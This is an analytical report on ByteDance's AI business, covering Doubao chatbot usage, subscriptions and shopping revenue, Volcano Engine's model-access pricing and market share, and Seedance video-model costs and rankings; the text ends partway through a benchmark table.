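The best figures for comparing Doubao with its rivals come from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use. Those rivals include Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, and DeepSeek, an independent AI company.

| App | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 million | 382 million | 419 million |
| Qwen | 166 million | 167 million | 158 million |
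| DeepSeek | 127 million | 130 million | 123 million |
| Yuanbao | 57 million | – | – |

Huxiu's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026) gives the March figures, 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gives the June figures, and 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026) gives the September figures. So the "300 million" that Outlook Business and others quoted when Zhang's fortune jumped in June was already well out of date.

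Doubao gained 74 million monthly users between March and September, while Qwen and DeepSeek together lost about 12 million. Doubao's only recent setback was in May, when it lost 6.1 million users after news of the subscription plans. It more than recovered in June, when it had 172% more users than a year earlier.

Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, called Doubao China's most used AI assistant, the Associated Press reported. That is clearly true of standalone apps. QuestMobile counted about 546 million users of these apps in September, and roughly three-quarters of them used Doubao. But it also counted 639 million users of assistants built into other apps, such as Alipay, and 783 million users of assistants installed by phone makers. The table leaves out people who use Alibaba's or Tencent's AI only inside another app, so it probably overstates Doubao's lead in overall AI use.

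Daily figures come from reports about ByteDance's internal data, not from QuestMobile. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025 and had passed 200 million by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). If so, nearly half of its monthly users open it on a typical day.

### How Douyin brought the users

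Insiders told TechNode (2025) that ByteDance spent less on marketing for Doubao than for any other product it has brought to 100 million daily users. Doubao relied instead on unpaid traffic from ByteDance's other apps, mainly Douyin and Toutiao.

Much of that traffic came from Douyin's creators, who posted videos of themselves using Doubao to entertain their children or choose their clothes. Viewers then tried it themselves and posted the images and videos they made with it, which introduced more people to Doubao. According to Sacra's *Doubao as ByteDance's AI Moat*, Doubao had 157 million monthly users by August 2025 and had overtaken DeepSeek.

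The low marketing budget may understate what this growth cost. If Douyin promoted Doubao in a slot it could have sold to an advertiser, ByteDance lost that income, even if the loss never appeared as marketing spending. A creator's own video about Doubao cost ByteDance much less, because Douyin would have shown another video instead. The split between these two sources of traffic isn't public.

No start-up could easily copy this, since few companies own an app with a billion users. Alibaba and Tencent do, but their chatbots are still far behind. Tencent owns WeChat, which is even larger than Douyin, yet its Yuanbao chatbot had only a sixth of Doubao's users in March. So Doubao's success is probably also partly due to the product itself. LatePost reported that ByteDance designed it early on as a friendly companion for everyday conversation, unlike ChatGPT, which was more of a tool.

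### How much do they use it?

In September, the average Doubao user opened it 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, according to QuestMobile figures reported by National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). DeepSeek's averages were similar, at 65.9 times and 136.7 minutes. Yuanbao's users opened it 38.7 times on average and Qwen's fewer than 20, so Qwen trails Doubao by more in total use than in number of users.

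Doubao's averages have started to fall. Uses per person were down 6.1% from June and minutes down 7.8%, while both rose for DeepSeek. Multiplying minutes by users gives the total time spent in Doubao:

June: 382 million × 143.7 minutes ≈ 54.9 billion minutes

September: 419 million × 132.5 minutes ≈ 55.5 billion minutes

Doubao's user count grew almost 10% in three months, but total time in the app grew only 1%. The newest users may be less interested than the early ones, or existing users may have cut back. These figures don't show which explanation is right, or how many new users stop using the app after a few weeks.

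Even before the fall, people spent little time in Doubao. Its users spend about four and a half minutes a day in it, while Douyin's users spend well over an hour and a half in Douyin. Douyin also has about 2.5 times as many users, so in total people spend at most about 2% as much time in Doubao as in Douyin.

Doubao is no longer ByteDance's second most popular app in China. Hongguo, which shows free short dramas, had overtaken it by September with 430 million users, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026).

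### Subscriptions

ByteDance began selling Doubao subscriptions on 24 June 2026. Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026) reported that the prices had appeared in Apple's app store in early May.

| Plan | Monthly price | Yearly price | Allowance for advanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | basic |
| Standard | 68 yuan ($10) | 688 yuan | at least 5 times the free plan |
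| Enhanced | 200 yuan ($29.50) | 2,048 yuan | 4 times the standard plan |
| Premium | 500 yuan ($73.80) | 5,088 yuan | 10 times the standard plan |

The dollar prices come from KrASIA's *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*. University students can buy the standard plan for 38 yuan a month for up to six months, according to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026).

Subscribers get a stronger model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, which can operate their computer and browser, run scheduled tasks and work with office documents. ByteDance has promised to continue improving the existing free features and keep them free, but it has made no promise about which future features will be free.

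By late July, ByteDance had not disclosed Doubao's subscriber count or subscription revenue. Morgan Stanley estimates the revenue at between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year. The low figure is based on 0.3% of 345 million users paying, and the high figure on 3% of 525 million. Both equal just under $100 per subscriber, close to the yearly price of the standard plan, so the bank seems to expect few people to buy the more expensive plans. Even $1.5 billion would be less than 1% of ByteDance's 2025 revenue.

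A 3% subscription rate seems possible. ChatGPT's was nearly 6% in February 2026, when it had more than 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users. But Chinese users have many free alternatives, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Yuanbao. Baidu charged 59.9 yuan a month for its best Ernie model from November 2023 but stopped in April 2025. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Kimi, reached yearly revenue of about $300 million by June 2026. Over 70% of that came from software developers, so Kimi's consumer subscriptions earned less than $90 million a year.

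Chinese users are willing to pay an average of only 48.3 yuan a month for AI, according to Huxiu. That is below Doubao's cheapest standard price, but the average doesn't show how much the keenest few per cent, who are most likely to subscribe, would pay. Doubao's audience is a bigger obstacle to subscriptions, because it includes many students and older people who have little use for automated office work. Some professionals also consider its office tools weaker than Kimi's at the same price.

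The few subscribers 钛媒体 interviewed had mixed opinions. An online seller paid 200 yuan a month and thought Doubao brought in at least 2,000 yuan of extra income. A blogger on the standard plan found the results more accurate than before, but used up the allowance after making a few spreadsheets and had to wait hours for more.

### Shopping inside the chat

Since March 2026, people have been able to buy goods from Douyin's sellers without leaving Doubao. If someone asks which washing machine to buy, Doubao can suggest one and take the order. Commission on these sales was Doubao's main source of income before subscriptions, and makes up most of the "less than 1 million yuan a day" that LatePost estimated.

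At first, Doubao suggested products only when users clearly wanted to buy something. 字母榜's *为了带货，豆包先开口了* (2026) describes how, before the Double 11 shopping festival in November, Doubao began sending Douyin shopping coupons to users who had not mentioned shopping, using a drop in temperature as the pretext. One coupon took 900 yuan off a 7,000 yuan order. Doubao also began showing Douyin's live shopping streams inside the chat.

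By 10 November, Doubao had a shopping page much like Douyin's, with an endless feed of products chosen for each user. When reporters at 字母榜 asked Doubao about laundry detergent, the feed showed them detergent. It also showed them beds after they had watched videos about beds on Douyin, which suggests the two apps share user data. ByteDance did not reply to questions about this.

These features should increase sales, but Douyin would have made some of those sales anyway. Doubao is also subsidizing them. During the festival, a box of milk that cost 113 yuan on Douyin cost 102 yuan in Doubao because of an extra subsidy. The commission would have to be about 10% of the price just to cover that. The subsidies may be temporary. In June, 36氪 reported a plan to use them to send Doubao's users to Douyin's shops in the third quarter and to have the system fully running in the fourth.

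Doubao also earns commission on hotel bookings. On 10 August, ByteDance raised the rate from 8% to about 12%, according to 极客前线阵地's *豆包AI助手酒店订单抽佣12%，对比美团携程算高吗？* (2026). Meituan, a large delivery and booking app, charges hotels 8% to 12%, and the travel agency Ctrip charges 15% to 20%. A 500 yuan room booked through Doubao would bring ByteDance about 60 yuan, nearly as much as a month's standard subscription.

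### Advertising and devices

Ordinary ads fit poorly into Doubao. Video apps can put an ad between two videos, but Doubao has few natural places for one when someone asks for a report or slides. Ads can also make people doubt the answers. Wang Xiaojie, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Huxiu that users could easily mistake an AI ad for "poisoning", meaning someone had tampered with the answer to sell them something.

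Neither problem rules out advertising, since OpenAI began putting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Doubao's unrequested coupons and product feed already look much like ads. ByteDance could charge sellers for a place in that feed, as it already does on Douyin. People spend little time in Doubao, which would limit the income, but someone asking what to buy is worth more to a seller than someone watching a dance video.

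ByteDance has also put Doubao into devices, releasing the Ola Friend earphones in October 2024 and a Doubao phone in 2025, according to 连线Insight's *豆包灰测打车背后* (2026). In late June 2026, it offered the phone's users the paid version of Doubao for free until the end of the year. Revenue from the devices is unknown, but the free subscriptions suggest that ByteDance currently cares more about getting people to use Doubao on a phone than about earning money from them. A phone with Doubao built in would also reach people who otherwise use the assistant installed by their phone's maker.

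### What do free users cost?

Doubao has to compute a new answer to every question, which uses chips and electricity, while Douyin can show the same video to one more viewer for almost nothing. A free Doubao user who asks more questions therefore costs ByteDance more money without necessarily bringing in any.

Estimates of the total cost of running Doubao differ enormously:

| Estimate | Cost per day | Cost per year |
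|---|---|---|
| LatePost, without training costs | at least tens of millions of yuan | – |
| Xsignal, a data firm | about 22 million yuan | about 8 billion yuan |
| Calculation from token use | over 82 million yuan | over 30 billion yuan |
| Guolian and Minsheng Securities | 130–240 million yuan | 47–88 billion yuan |
| Calculation circulated on CSDN, a developers' site | 720 million yuan | 263 billion yuan |

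Xsignal's estimate and the 30 billion yuan figure appear in DoNews's *豆包撕掉了“体面”，然后呢？* (2026). The two largest estimates were reported by Huxiu.

The CSDN calculation is almost certainly far too high. It multiplies 4 yuan per million tokens (the small units in which AI use is measured) by 180 trillion tokens a day, but that total covers every use of the Doubao models, including by companies that pay for them through Volcano Engine. The result is also more than the 200 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly planned to invest in all of its AI in 2026. The 30 billion yuan figure may well have the same flaw.

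Xsignal's estimate is more believable, partly because it roughly agrees with LatePost's. At 8 billion yuan a year, Doubao would cost about 0.02 yuan each time someone opened it.

The illustrative calculation below shows how much Doubao would need to earn to cover 8 billion or 30 billion yuan a year. It uses Doubao's 382 million monthly users in June 2026, the standard subscription price of 68 yuan a month, and an assumed 6% commission on shopping.

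| | If Doubao costs 8 billion yuan | If it costs 30 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed per user per month | 1.7 yuan ($0.26) | 6.5 yuan ($0.97) |
| Subscribers needed, with no other income | 9.8 million (2.6% of users) | 36.8 million (9.6% of users) |
| Shopping sales needed, with no other income | 133 billion yuan | 500 billion yuan |

At the lower cost, subscriptions alone could pay for Doubao if about 2.6% of users subscribed, which is near the top of Morgan Stanley's range. At the higher cost, even ChatGPT's subscription rate would not be enough. The required rate is probably somewhat higher in both cases, because app stores take a share of many subscriptions and subscribers use more computing power than other users. The calculation also leaves out the cost of developing the models.

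Shopping may be the easier route. Sales of 133 billion yuan are only 3% of what people bought through Douyin in 2025, but they would have to be extra sales. Doubao was far from that in the spring, when its income of 1 million yuan a day was less than 5% of even the lower cost.

ByteDance can afford the difference. The two costs equal about $1.2 billion and $4.5 billion, or roughly 3% and 11% of the $42 billion it probably earned in 2025. This makes it easier to believe ByteDance's statement to Caixin that costs had not forced it to introduce subscriptions. People close to the company said the charges were for complex tasks that need much more computing power. Li Chengdong, founder of the consultancy Dolphin, attributed the charges to a "need to balance cost and scale", according to an AFP report in The News. Both explanations can be true, because a few people with demanding tasks can use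 as much computing power as a great many who only chat.

### From chatbot to personal assistant

ByteDance wants Doubao to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On 22 June, it began testing a taxi service with some users in Beijing and Hangzhou. A user states a destination, Doubao works out the route and fare, and the ride-hailing company Caocao sends a car once the user confirms. As part of the same effort, the paid version can operate a computer, and ByteDance plans a business version that connects to companies' internal systems. TechNode reported that ByteDance has also cut the team working on Doubao's general chat, which had roughly 50 people, by about half and moved some of them to work on making money from the app.

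An assistant of this kind could earn a commission on each taxi, hotel or meal it arranges, but it would depend on companies that ByteDance does not own. Alibaba has built Qwen into its shopping, payment and office apps, and Tencent has put an assistant called Xiaowei into WeChat. Both have good reason to keep those services for their own AI. Doubao's weakness is in the services Douyin does not offer. It already sells Douyin's goods, so it is hard to accept DoNews's argument that it lacks any shopping, payment or social network to rely on.

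Doubao also starts out behind its rivals in office work. QuestMobile counted 142 million monthly users of AI office tools in September. The three products it highlighted all belong to rivals, and the largest of them, WorkBuddy, had 32 million users.

Regulation affects Doubao and its Chinese rivals in much the same way. Since August 2023, companies that offer AI chatbots to the Chinese public have been responsible for what their models produce, and have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. ChatGPT, which would be Doubao's strongest foreign competitor, is not available in China.

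Trust could be a problem more specific to ByteDance, because it earns more when Doubao recommends something sold on Douyin. A personal assistant is most useful when it knows a lot about its user and recommends what is best for them. Doubao's new shopping feed does let users give a lower price elsewhere as a reason for rejecting a product, an option that Douyin's shopping page did not offer in November.

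## What does Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, sell?

Volcano Engine rents out computing power and sells access to ByteDance's AI models by the token. The models brought in about 1.5 billion yuan ($220 million) in 2025, a small part of the cloud arm's revenue. By July 2026, ByteDance put its whole model business's annualized revenue at $4 billion, less than 2% of the group's revenue.

### Rented computers and rented models

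Volcano Engine rents out servers and storage in its data centres, and customers run their own software on them. It came late to this market. It faces tougher competition in services based on ordinary processors, according to KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race*, and has bet instead on AI models and the graphics chips that run them.

The industry calls the sale of access to models *model-as-a-service*, or MaaS. The customer's program sends text, pictures or video to a model on Volcano Engine's machines and gets an answer back. The customer needs no chips of its own and pays only for the model's input and output.

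Demand for models can also create demand for rented computers. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, needs somewhere to run the code it writes. Volcano Engine offers "sandboxes" for this, sealed-off environments where an agent's mistakes can't damage anything else. In September it was preparing to launch sandboxes that use a new processor from the chip designer Arm, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026).

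Volcano Engine's sales staff now also sell office software. On 30 July, ByteDance merged them with the sales team of Feishu, its workplace app (杨, 2026, *字节跳动To B战略升级*). Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, runs the combined unit. Doubao Work, an AI product for office tasks, came out on 25 August. By 18 November, its annual recurring revenue from business customers had passed 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), according to 吕 (2026) in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. Some of those customers probably came from Feishu.

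### From prompt to bill

To use a model, a customer opens an account and gets a key, a password that the customer's software attaches to each request so that Volcano Engine can bill the right account. The request specifies a model and contains the prompt. Volcano Engine's software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model then works in two stages.

The model reads the whole prompt in the "prefill" stage, then writes the answer one token at a time in the "decode" stage. Reading costs less per token because the chips can process many input tokens at once, while each output token depends on the one before it.

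If a prompt begins with text that the model has recently processed, Volcano Engine can reuse the stored results instead of computing them again. This is called caching, and customers pay much less for cached input.

The main current model is Doubao 2.1 Pro, released on 23 June 2026. It costs 6 yuan per million tokens for input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

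Suppose an online shop uses the model to answer customers' questions. Every prompt includes the same 15,000 tokens of product details and shop rules, which are already in the cache. The customer's messages and order history add 5,000 tokens, and the answer is 1,000 tokens long.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 15,000 | 1.2 yuan | 0.018 yuan |
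| New input | 5,000 | 6 yuan | 0.030 yuan |
| Output | 1,000 | 30 yuan | 0.030 yuan |
| Total | 21,000 | | 0.078 yuan |

The answer costs the shop just over one US cent. Without caching, it would cost 0.15 yuan, nearly twice as much. For 100,000 daily questions, the shop would pay 7,800 yuan a day, or about $1,150.

The average price in this example is 3.7 yuan per million tokens. Volcano Engine advertises an average of 1.96 yuan for coding and agents, as 张 reported in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. The average falls to that level if 90% of the input is cached and output makes up 1% of all tokens. So much of the input can be cached because an agent resends much of the same material at every step. A customer whose prompts rarely repeat, or who needs long answers, would pay a much higher average price.

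A cheaper version called Turbo costs $0.41 per million input tokens and $2.07 per million output tokens, according to the model directory LLM Reference. Those prices are a little under half of Pro's. Large customers can get discounts through a savings plan that combines their spending on text and video models.

### How many tokens, and whose?

Daily use of the Doubao models has grown 1,500-fold in about two years:

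| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion |
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion |
| March 2026 | over 100 trillion |
| Early April 2026 | over 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | over 180 trillion |

The May 2025 figure is from Zhang (2025), and the March figure is from CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). The others are from National Business Daily, including 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*.

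In *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, a KrASIA interview with Tan, Cheng writes that daily use has grown 50% since the end of 2025. That is probably a mistake, because it would put daily use at 120 trillion in December, and the models only reached that level around the start of April.

These totals include ByteDance's own apps, such as the Doubao chatbot, as well as outside customers, according to Huxiu's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026). ByteDance has not published the split, but figures from the research firm IDC allow a rough estimate because IDC counts only tokens that businesses use through public cloud services.

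In late December 2025, businesses in China were using 9.6 trillion tokens a day from all providers, according to IDC. Volcano Engine's share for the year was 49.5%, so its Chinese customers were using roughly 4.8 trillion a day. Within three months, total use of ByteDance's Doubao models had passed 100 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's own apps almost certainly accounted for most of that, even though outside demand was growing quickly and IDC's figures leave out customers abroad.

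The balance may be shifting towards customers. IDC expects businesses in China to use about 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026, an average of 110 trillion a day. Half of that daily average, 55 trillion, would be about 30% of the Doubao total in June.

Even among paying customers, token counts are a poor guide to revenue. In March, ByteDance listed its video model Seedance 2.0 at 46 yuan per million tokens, DoNews reported. That is nearly eight times the price of new text input on Doubao 2.1 Pro, so a customer that moves from text to video can pay much more without using more tokens.

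### Revenue and the 15 billion yuan target

Volcano Engine as a whole had revenue of over 12 billion yuan in 2024 and aimed for more than 25 billion in 2025, according to Zhang. It is unclear whether it reached that target. If it did, model access made up only about 6% of the total.

The 2026 revenue target of 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) covers only model access. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr (36氪) published the original report, and its sister publication KrASIA carried it in English as Cheng's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. The target was 10 billion yuan at the end of 2025, and Volcano Engine raised it almost every month until it reached 15 billion in April. That is ten times the actual revenue for 2025.

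Tan confirmed in the KrASIA interview that the target had gone up, but would not confirm the amount. Tan said that each year the team thinks the target is too hard in January, then raises it by the middle of the year.

The $4 billion figure is a different measure. ByteDance disclosed it on 30 July as the *annualised run rate* of its large-model business, based on average consumption that month, according to Caixin Global (2026). A run rate multiplies one month's business by 12, so the figure is what a year would bring if every month were like July, not what the business earned over the past year.

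At this rate, the business brings in about 2.3 billion yuan a month, or 13.6 billion in the second half of 2026. Huxiu's article, by an outside contributor, estimates that around 90% comes from business customers, which would be about 12 billion yuan. Volcano Engine would then need only about 3 billion from the first half to reach its target. That seems achievable, since Seedance alone reportedly brought in more than 1 billion yuan in a single month. (Tan told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that the Seedance figures in circulation were too high.)

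This calculation assumes that "consumption" means sales to outside customers. ByteDance has not explained the term or said which products belong to the large-model business. If the figure included Douyin's use of the models at an internal price, some of the $4 billion would be payments from one part of ByteDance to another.

IDC put the Chinese public-cloud market for model access at 3.07 billion yuan in 2025, with Volcano Engine taking more than 40%. That means at least 1.2 billion yuan in sales, reasonably close to 36Kr's 1.5 billion. For 2026, IDC forecast a market of 18.6 billion yuan, which is less than ByteDance's July run rate alone. Either demand has grown much faster than IDC expected, or much of the $4 billion comes from sales that IDC doesn't count, such as those abroad.

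### A large share of a small market

Volcano Engine accounted for 49.5% of the tokens that businesses in China used through public cloud services in 2025, according to IDC. Its share was 49.2% in the first half of that year and 46.4% in an earlier IDC report. These figures exclude the Doubao chatbot and ByteDance's other apps, as Cheng notes in *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*. They also exclude models that customers run on their own machines, which many government bodies and banks prefer for security reasons.

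Volcano Engine's share of revenue is a few percentage points lower than its share of tokens, so it earns less per token than the average provider. The rankings further down differ as well:

| Rank in 2025 | By tokens | By revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volcano Engine | Volcano Engine |
| 2 | Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
| 3 | Baidu AI Cloud | Baidu AI Cloud |
| 4 | SiliconFlow | Zhipu |
| 5 | China Mobile Cloud | China Mobile Cloud |

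Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud are outside the top five on both measures. These rankings are a poor guide to their overall size, because a provider that mainly rents out servers or installs models on customers' own machines hardly appears in them.

Volcano Engine is far behind Alibaba in the wider cloud business. Alibaba Cloud had more than 80 billion yuan in revenue in 2024, nearly seven times Volcano Engine's. The whole Chinese market for model access in 2025 was less than 4% of Alibaba Cloud's 2024 revenue. Alibaba could therefore accurately call itself China's largest cloud company, and Volcano Engine could accurately call itself the largest seller of AI models.

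ByteDance also claimed in July that its $4 billion exceeded the combined run rate of all other Chinese model developers, without naming them. Huxiu gathered figures for the main candidates:

| Company | Yearly run rate | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 27.2 billion yuan | July | large-model business |
| Alibaba | over 8 billion yuan | May | AI models and applications, including some rented computing |
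| Zhipu | about 6.8 billion yuan | July | model access and coding subscriptions |
| DeepSeek | 2.7–3.4 billion yuan | July | mostly model access |
| Moonshot AI | about 2 billion yuan | June | mostly model access |

The four rivals' figures add up to about 20 billion yuan, so the claim holds by these figures. But Alibaba's figure is two months older than ByteDance's, and Tan says the market grows five- to tenfold a year. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was aiming for 30 billion yuan by the end of 2026. If Alibaba reaches that target, it will have exceeded ByteDance's July figure, though Alibaba defines AI revenue more broadly.

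### Customers in China and abroad

Volcano Engine had more than 1 million business and individual users of its models by June 2026. About 200 companies had each used more than a trillion tokens, up from 100 at the end of 2025 and 140 in April. Tan described the trillion tokens as a cumulative total, while 证券时报 described them as yearly use. A cumulative count doesn't fall when customers leave, but Tan said that practically none of the original 100 had left.

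At the advertised average price of 1.96 yuan per million, a trillion tokens costs about 2 million yuan, or $290,000. Two hundred customers that each used exactly a trillion tokens would bring in about 400 million yuan, a small fraction of the 15 billion yuan target. Much of the revenue must come from customers that use far more tokens or pay higher prices, as video customers do.

Across all Chinese providers, the main buyers of AI models are internet companies in games, entertainment and education, along with makers of office software, cars, phones and consumer goods. They use the models for role-playing characters, short dramas, marketing, search and document work. IDC describes an investment firm that summarises dozens of contracts at once, using 2 million tokens each time. If nearly all of those tokens were new input, each run would cost about 12 yuan on Doubao 2.1 Pro.

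Volcano Engine's named partners include the office software WPS and the Chinese version of Unity, a tool for making games. It is also working with the carmaker Seres on a new car brand. In the first half of 2026, Volcano Engine had 45% of China's market for AI systems in car cockpits, according to IDC figures in Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). That market was worth only 710 million yuan, so Volcano Engine's share came to about 320 million yuan.

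Outside China, ByteDance sells cloud services and models through BytePlus, which it set up in the same year as Volcano Engine. BytePlus's customers include foreign companies and Chinese companies expanding abroad, and Tan named the advertising group WPP as a partner.

ByteDance doesn't publish revenue for BytePlus, but sales of Seedance suggest its business abroad has grown quickly. In late March 2026, Seedance 2.0 was not yet on sale outside China. By June, overseas markets made up almost half of Seedance's business, Tan said, and by early November they accounted for half of its revenue, according to a 36Kr report cited in TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026).

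Tan also said that Seedance brought in more than half of model revenue. Together, these shares imply that at least about a quarter of all model revenue now comes from abroad. If the same split applies to the 15 billion yuan target, about 11 billion would come from China, which is 60% of the market IDC forecast. That is well above Volcano Engine's 2025 share, another sign that either IDC's forecast was too low or the target is very ambitious.

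### Prices since 2024

In May 2024, Volcano Engine launched its Doubao service at 99.3% below the usual industry price. Rivals soon cut their prices to similar levels. Volcano Engine wanted to increase use as fast as possible and gave its sales staff several times as much credit for selling model access as for selling the same value of ordinary cloud services.

Some of the savings behind the low price were real. Volcano Engine was early to use caching on a large scale and to run the reading and writing stages on different machines, each suited to its task. Such systems are expensive to build and maintain, so they pay off only for a provider with a lot of traffic. Tan gave the example that using servers one percentage point more efficiently is worth 100 times as much with a million servers as with 10,000. Traffic from ByteDance's own apps brings in no outside revenue, but it helps spread the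 engineering cost.

Since then, the price of the main model has risen steeply. The table shows what a request with 20,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output would cost with three generations of the model:

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6 (June 2025) | 0.8 yuan | 8 yuan | 0.024 yuan |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 3.2 yuan | 16 yuan | 0.080 yuan |
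| Doubao 2.1 Pro (June 2026) | 6 yuan | 30 yuan | 0.150 yuan |

The Doubao 1.6 prices are from 周 (2025), and the 2.0 Pro prices are from a price list at token-plan.pages.dev. Both sets of prices apply to prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

The same request costs six times as much as it did a year earlier, although the newer model is much more capable and may need fewer attempts to finish a job. Volcano Engine has said it will not follow rivals in raising prices, but it can keep each existing model's price the same and still charge more for the next one. Tan explained the price change by saying that models in 2024 "were only worth that much at the time". Securities Times (证券时报) reported that Doubao 2.1 Pro still costs nearly 80% less to use than Anthropic's leading models.

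Customers may still be paying less per token on average. IDC's totals imply an average price of 1.58 yuan per million tokens in 2025, and its forecast implies 0.47 yuan in 2026. Agents could explain part of this fall because they use enormous numbers of cheap cached tokens. But if IDC has underestimated revenue, as ByteDance's run rate suggests, the average price will fall by less.

### What is known of margins

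Tan says Volcano Engine has always wanted growth with a positive *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, such as chips and electricity. The company has not published its gross margin. LatePost put the margin on Seedance at 70%, according to Huxiu. Text models probably have lower margins, because more companies compete to sell them and Volcano Engine charges less per token than the average provider.

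A gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the models, which ByteDance's research department, Seed, bears. So Volcano Engine could report a healthy margin while ByteDance's AI work as a whole loses money. If Volcano Engine listed separately, it would have to publish accounts, but Tan told The Paper in June that there were no plans for a listing.

Future margins depend largely on whether the models stay competitive, because a developer can switch to another provider by changing a few lines of code. Tan argues that customers will be less likely to leave once they build models into their security and production systems. Doubao's text models already trail some Chinese rivals. ByteDance had planned to release Doubao 2.2 in August, but it had not appeared by early December, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”*, while Zhipu and Moonshot AI had both released newer models. Doubao Work has begun offering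 models from Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek alongside ByteDance's own. That may help ByteDance keep customers, but the company probably earns less when they choose a rival's model.

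## What do Seedance and the other AI products add?

Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, brings in more than half of the company's AI model revenue. At the July 2026 rate, that is perhaps $2 billion a year, or about 1% of ByteDance's total revenue. AI may well add more by improving advertising on Douyin and TikTok, but ByteDance counts that money as advertising revenue.

### What Seedance does

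Seedance generates a video clip with a matching soundtrack from a written description, and users can add pictures, video or sound as reference material. The current version, 2.5, makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). When Seedance 2.5 came out, Google's Gemini Omni Flash was limited to clips of about 10 seconds, as Kobsik (2026) noted in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*.

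Reference files matter most to people who make video for a living. A drama needs the same face in every shot, and an advertiser needs to show the real product, which is hard to describe exactly in words. Users can also edit part of a clip instead of generating all of it again. Chinese creators call repeated attempts "drawing cards", because each one costs money and may be useless.

| Version | Release | Main change |
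|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2025 | first version |
| 1.5 Pro | December 2025 | added sound |
| 2.0 | February 2026 in China, 9 April for developers worldwide | one model for video and sound |
| 2.5 | 31 July 2026 | 30-second clips, up to 50 reference files |
| 2.5 Flash | 12 November 2026 | faster and cheaper, up to 720p |

The dates for the first two versions and the April launch come from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog. *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) confirms the February release.

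In June, ByteDance announced Seedance 2.5 as a "native 4K" model (The Next Web, *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*), but 4K did not go on general sale until 16 November. Seedance 3.0 is reportedly due in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

### What a clip costs

Longer or sharper clips use more tokens, so they cost developers more. Outside China, Seedance 2.5 costs $10.70 per million tokens and Flash costs $7, according to Yam News's *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API* (2026). A five-second Flash clip at 720p costs about $0.76, which gives the number of tokens:

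$0.76 ÷ $7 × 1 million ≈ 108,600 tokens, or about 21,700 a second

If the full version uses the same number, the clip costs $1.16, or $0.23 a second.

In China, Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens, or 42 yuan if the customer supplies video as input, 凤凰网科技 reported in *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026). The 70 yuan price is 52% higher than Seedance 2.0's and is equivalent to about 1.5 yuan per second of 720p video. Customers can still get a newer model for almost exactly the price of Seedance 2.0 by using Flash, which costs 0.99 yuan per second.

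Suppose a studio makes a drama of 60 one-minute episodes with Seedance 2.5 and needs four attempts for each usable clip. Generating the required 14,400 seconds of video would cost about 22,000 yuan ($3,200), or about 14,300 yuan with Flash. Neither figure includes the script or the labor of choosing and editing clips. By comparison, the 2016 shoot of the costume drama *Ruyi's Royal Love in the Palace* had a budget of 300 million yuan and a crew of 600, according to 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*. An AI short drama is much simpler, but at these prices an amateur can make one at home.

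### How good is it?

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, shows evaluators two videos made from the same picture, without saying which model made which. It turns their choices into an Elo score, the system used to rate chess players. As of 26 October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* had these models at the top for video with sound:

| Model | Elo score | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
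| MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1140 | $4.80 |
| FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1138 | $2.55 |
| **Seedance 2.5** | 1138 | $34.12 |
| Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1132 | $9.12 |
| Alibaba's Wan 3.0 | 1127 | $12.00 |
| MiniMax H3 Max | 1125 | $5.76 |
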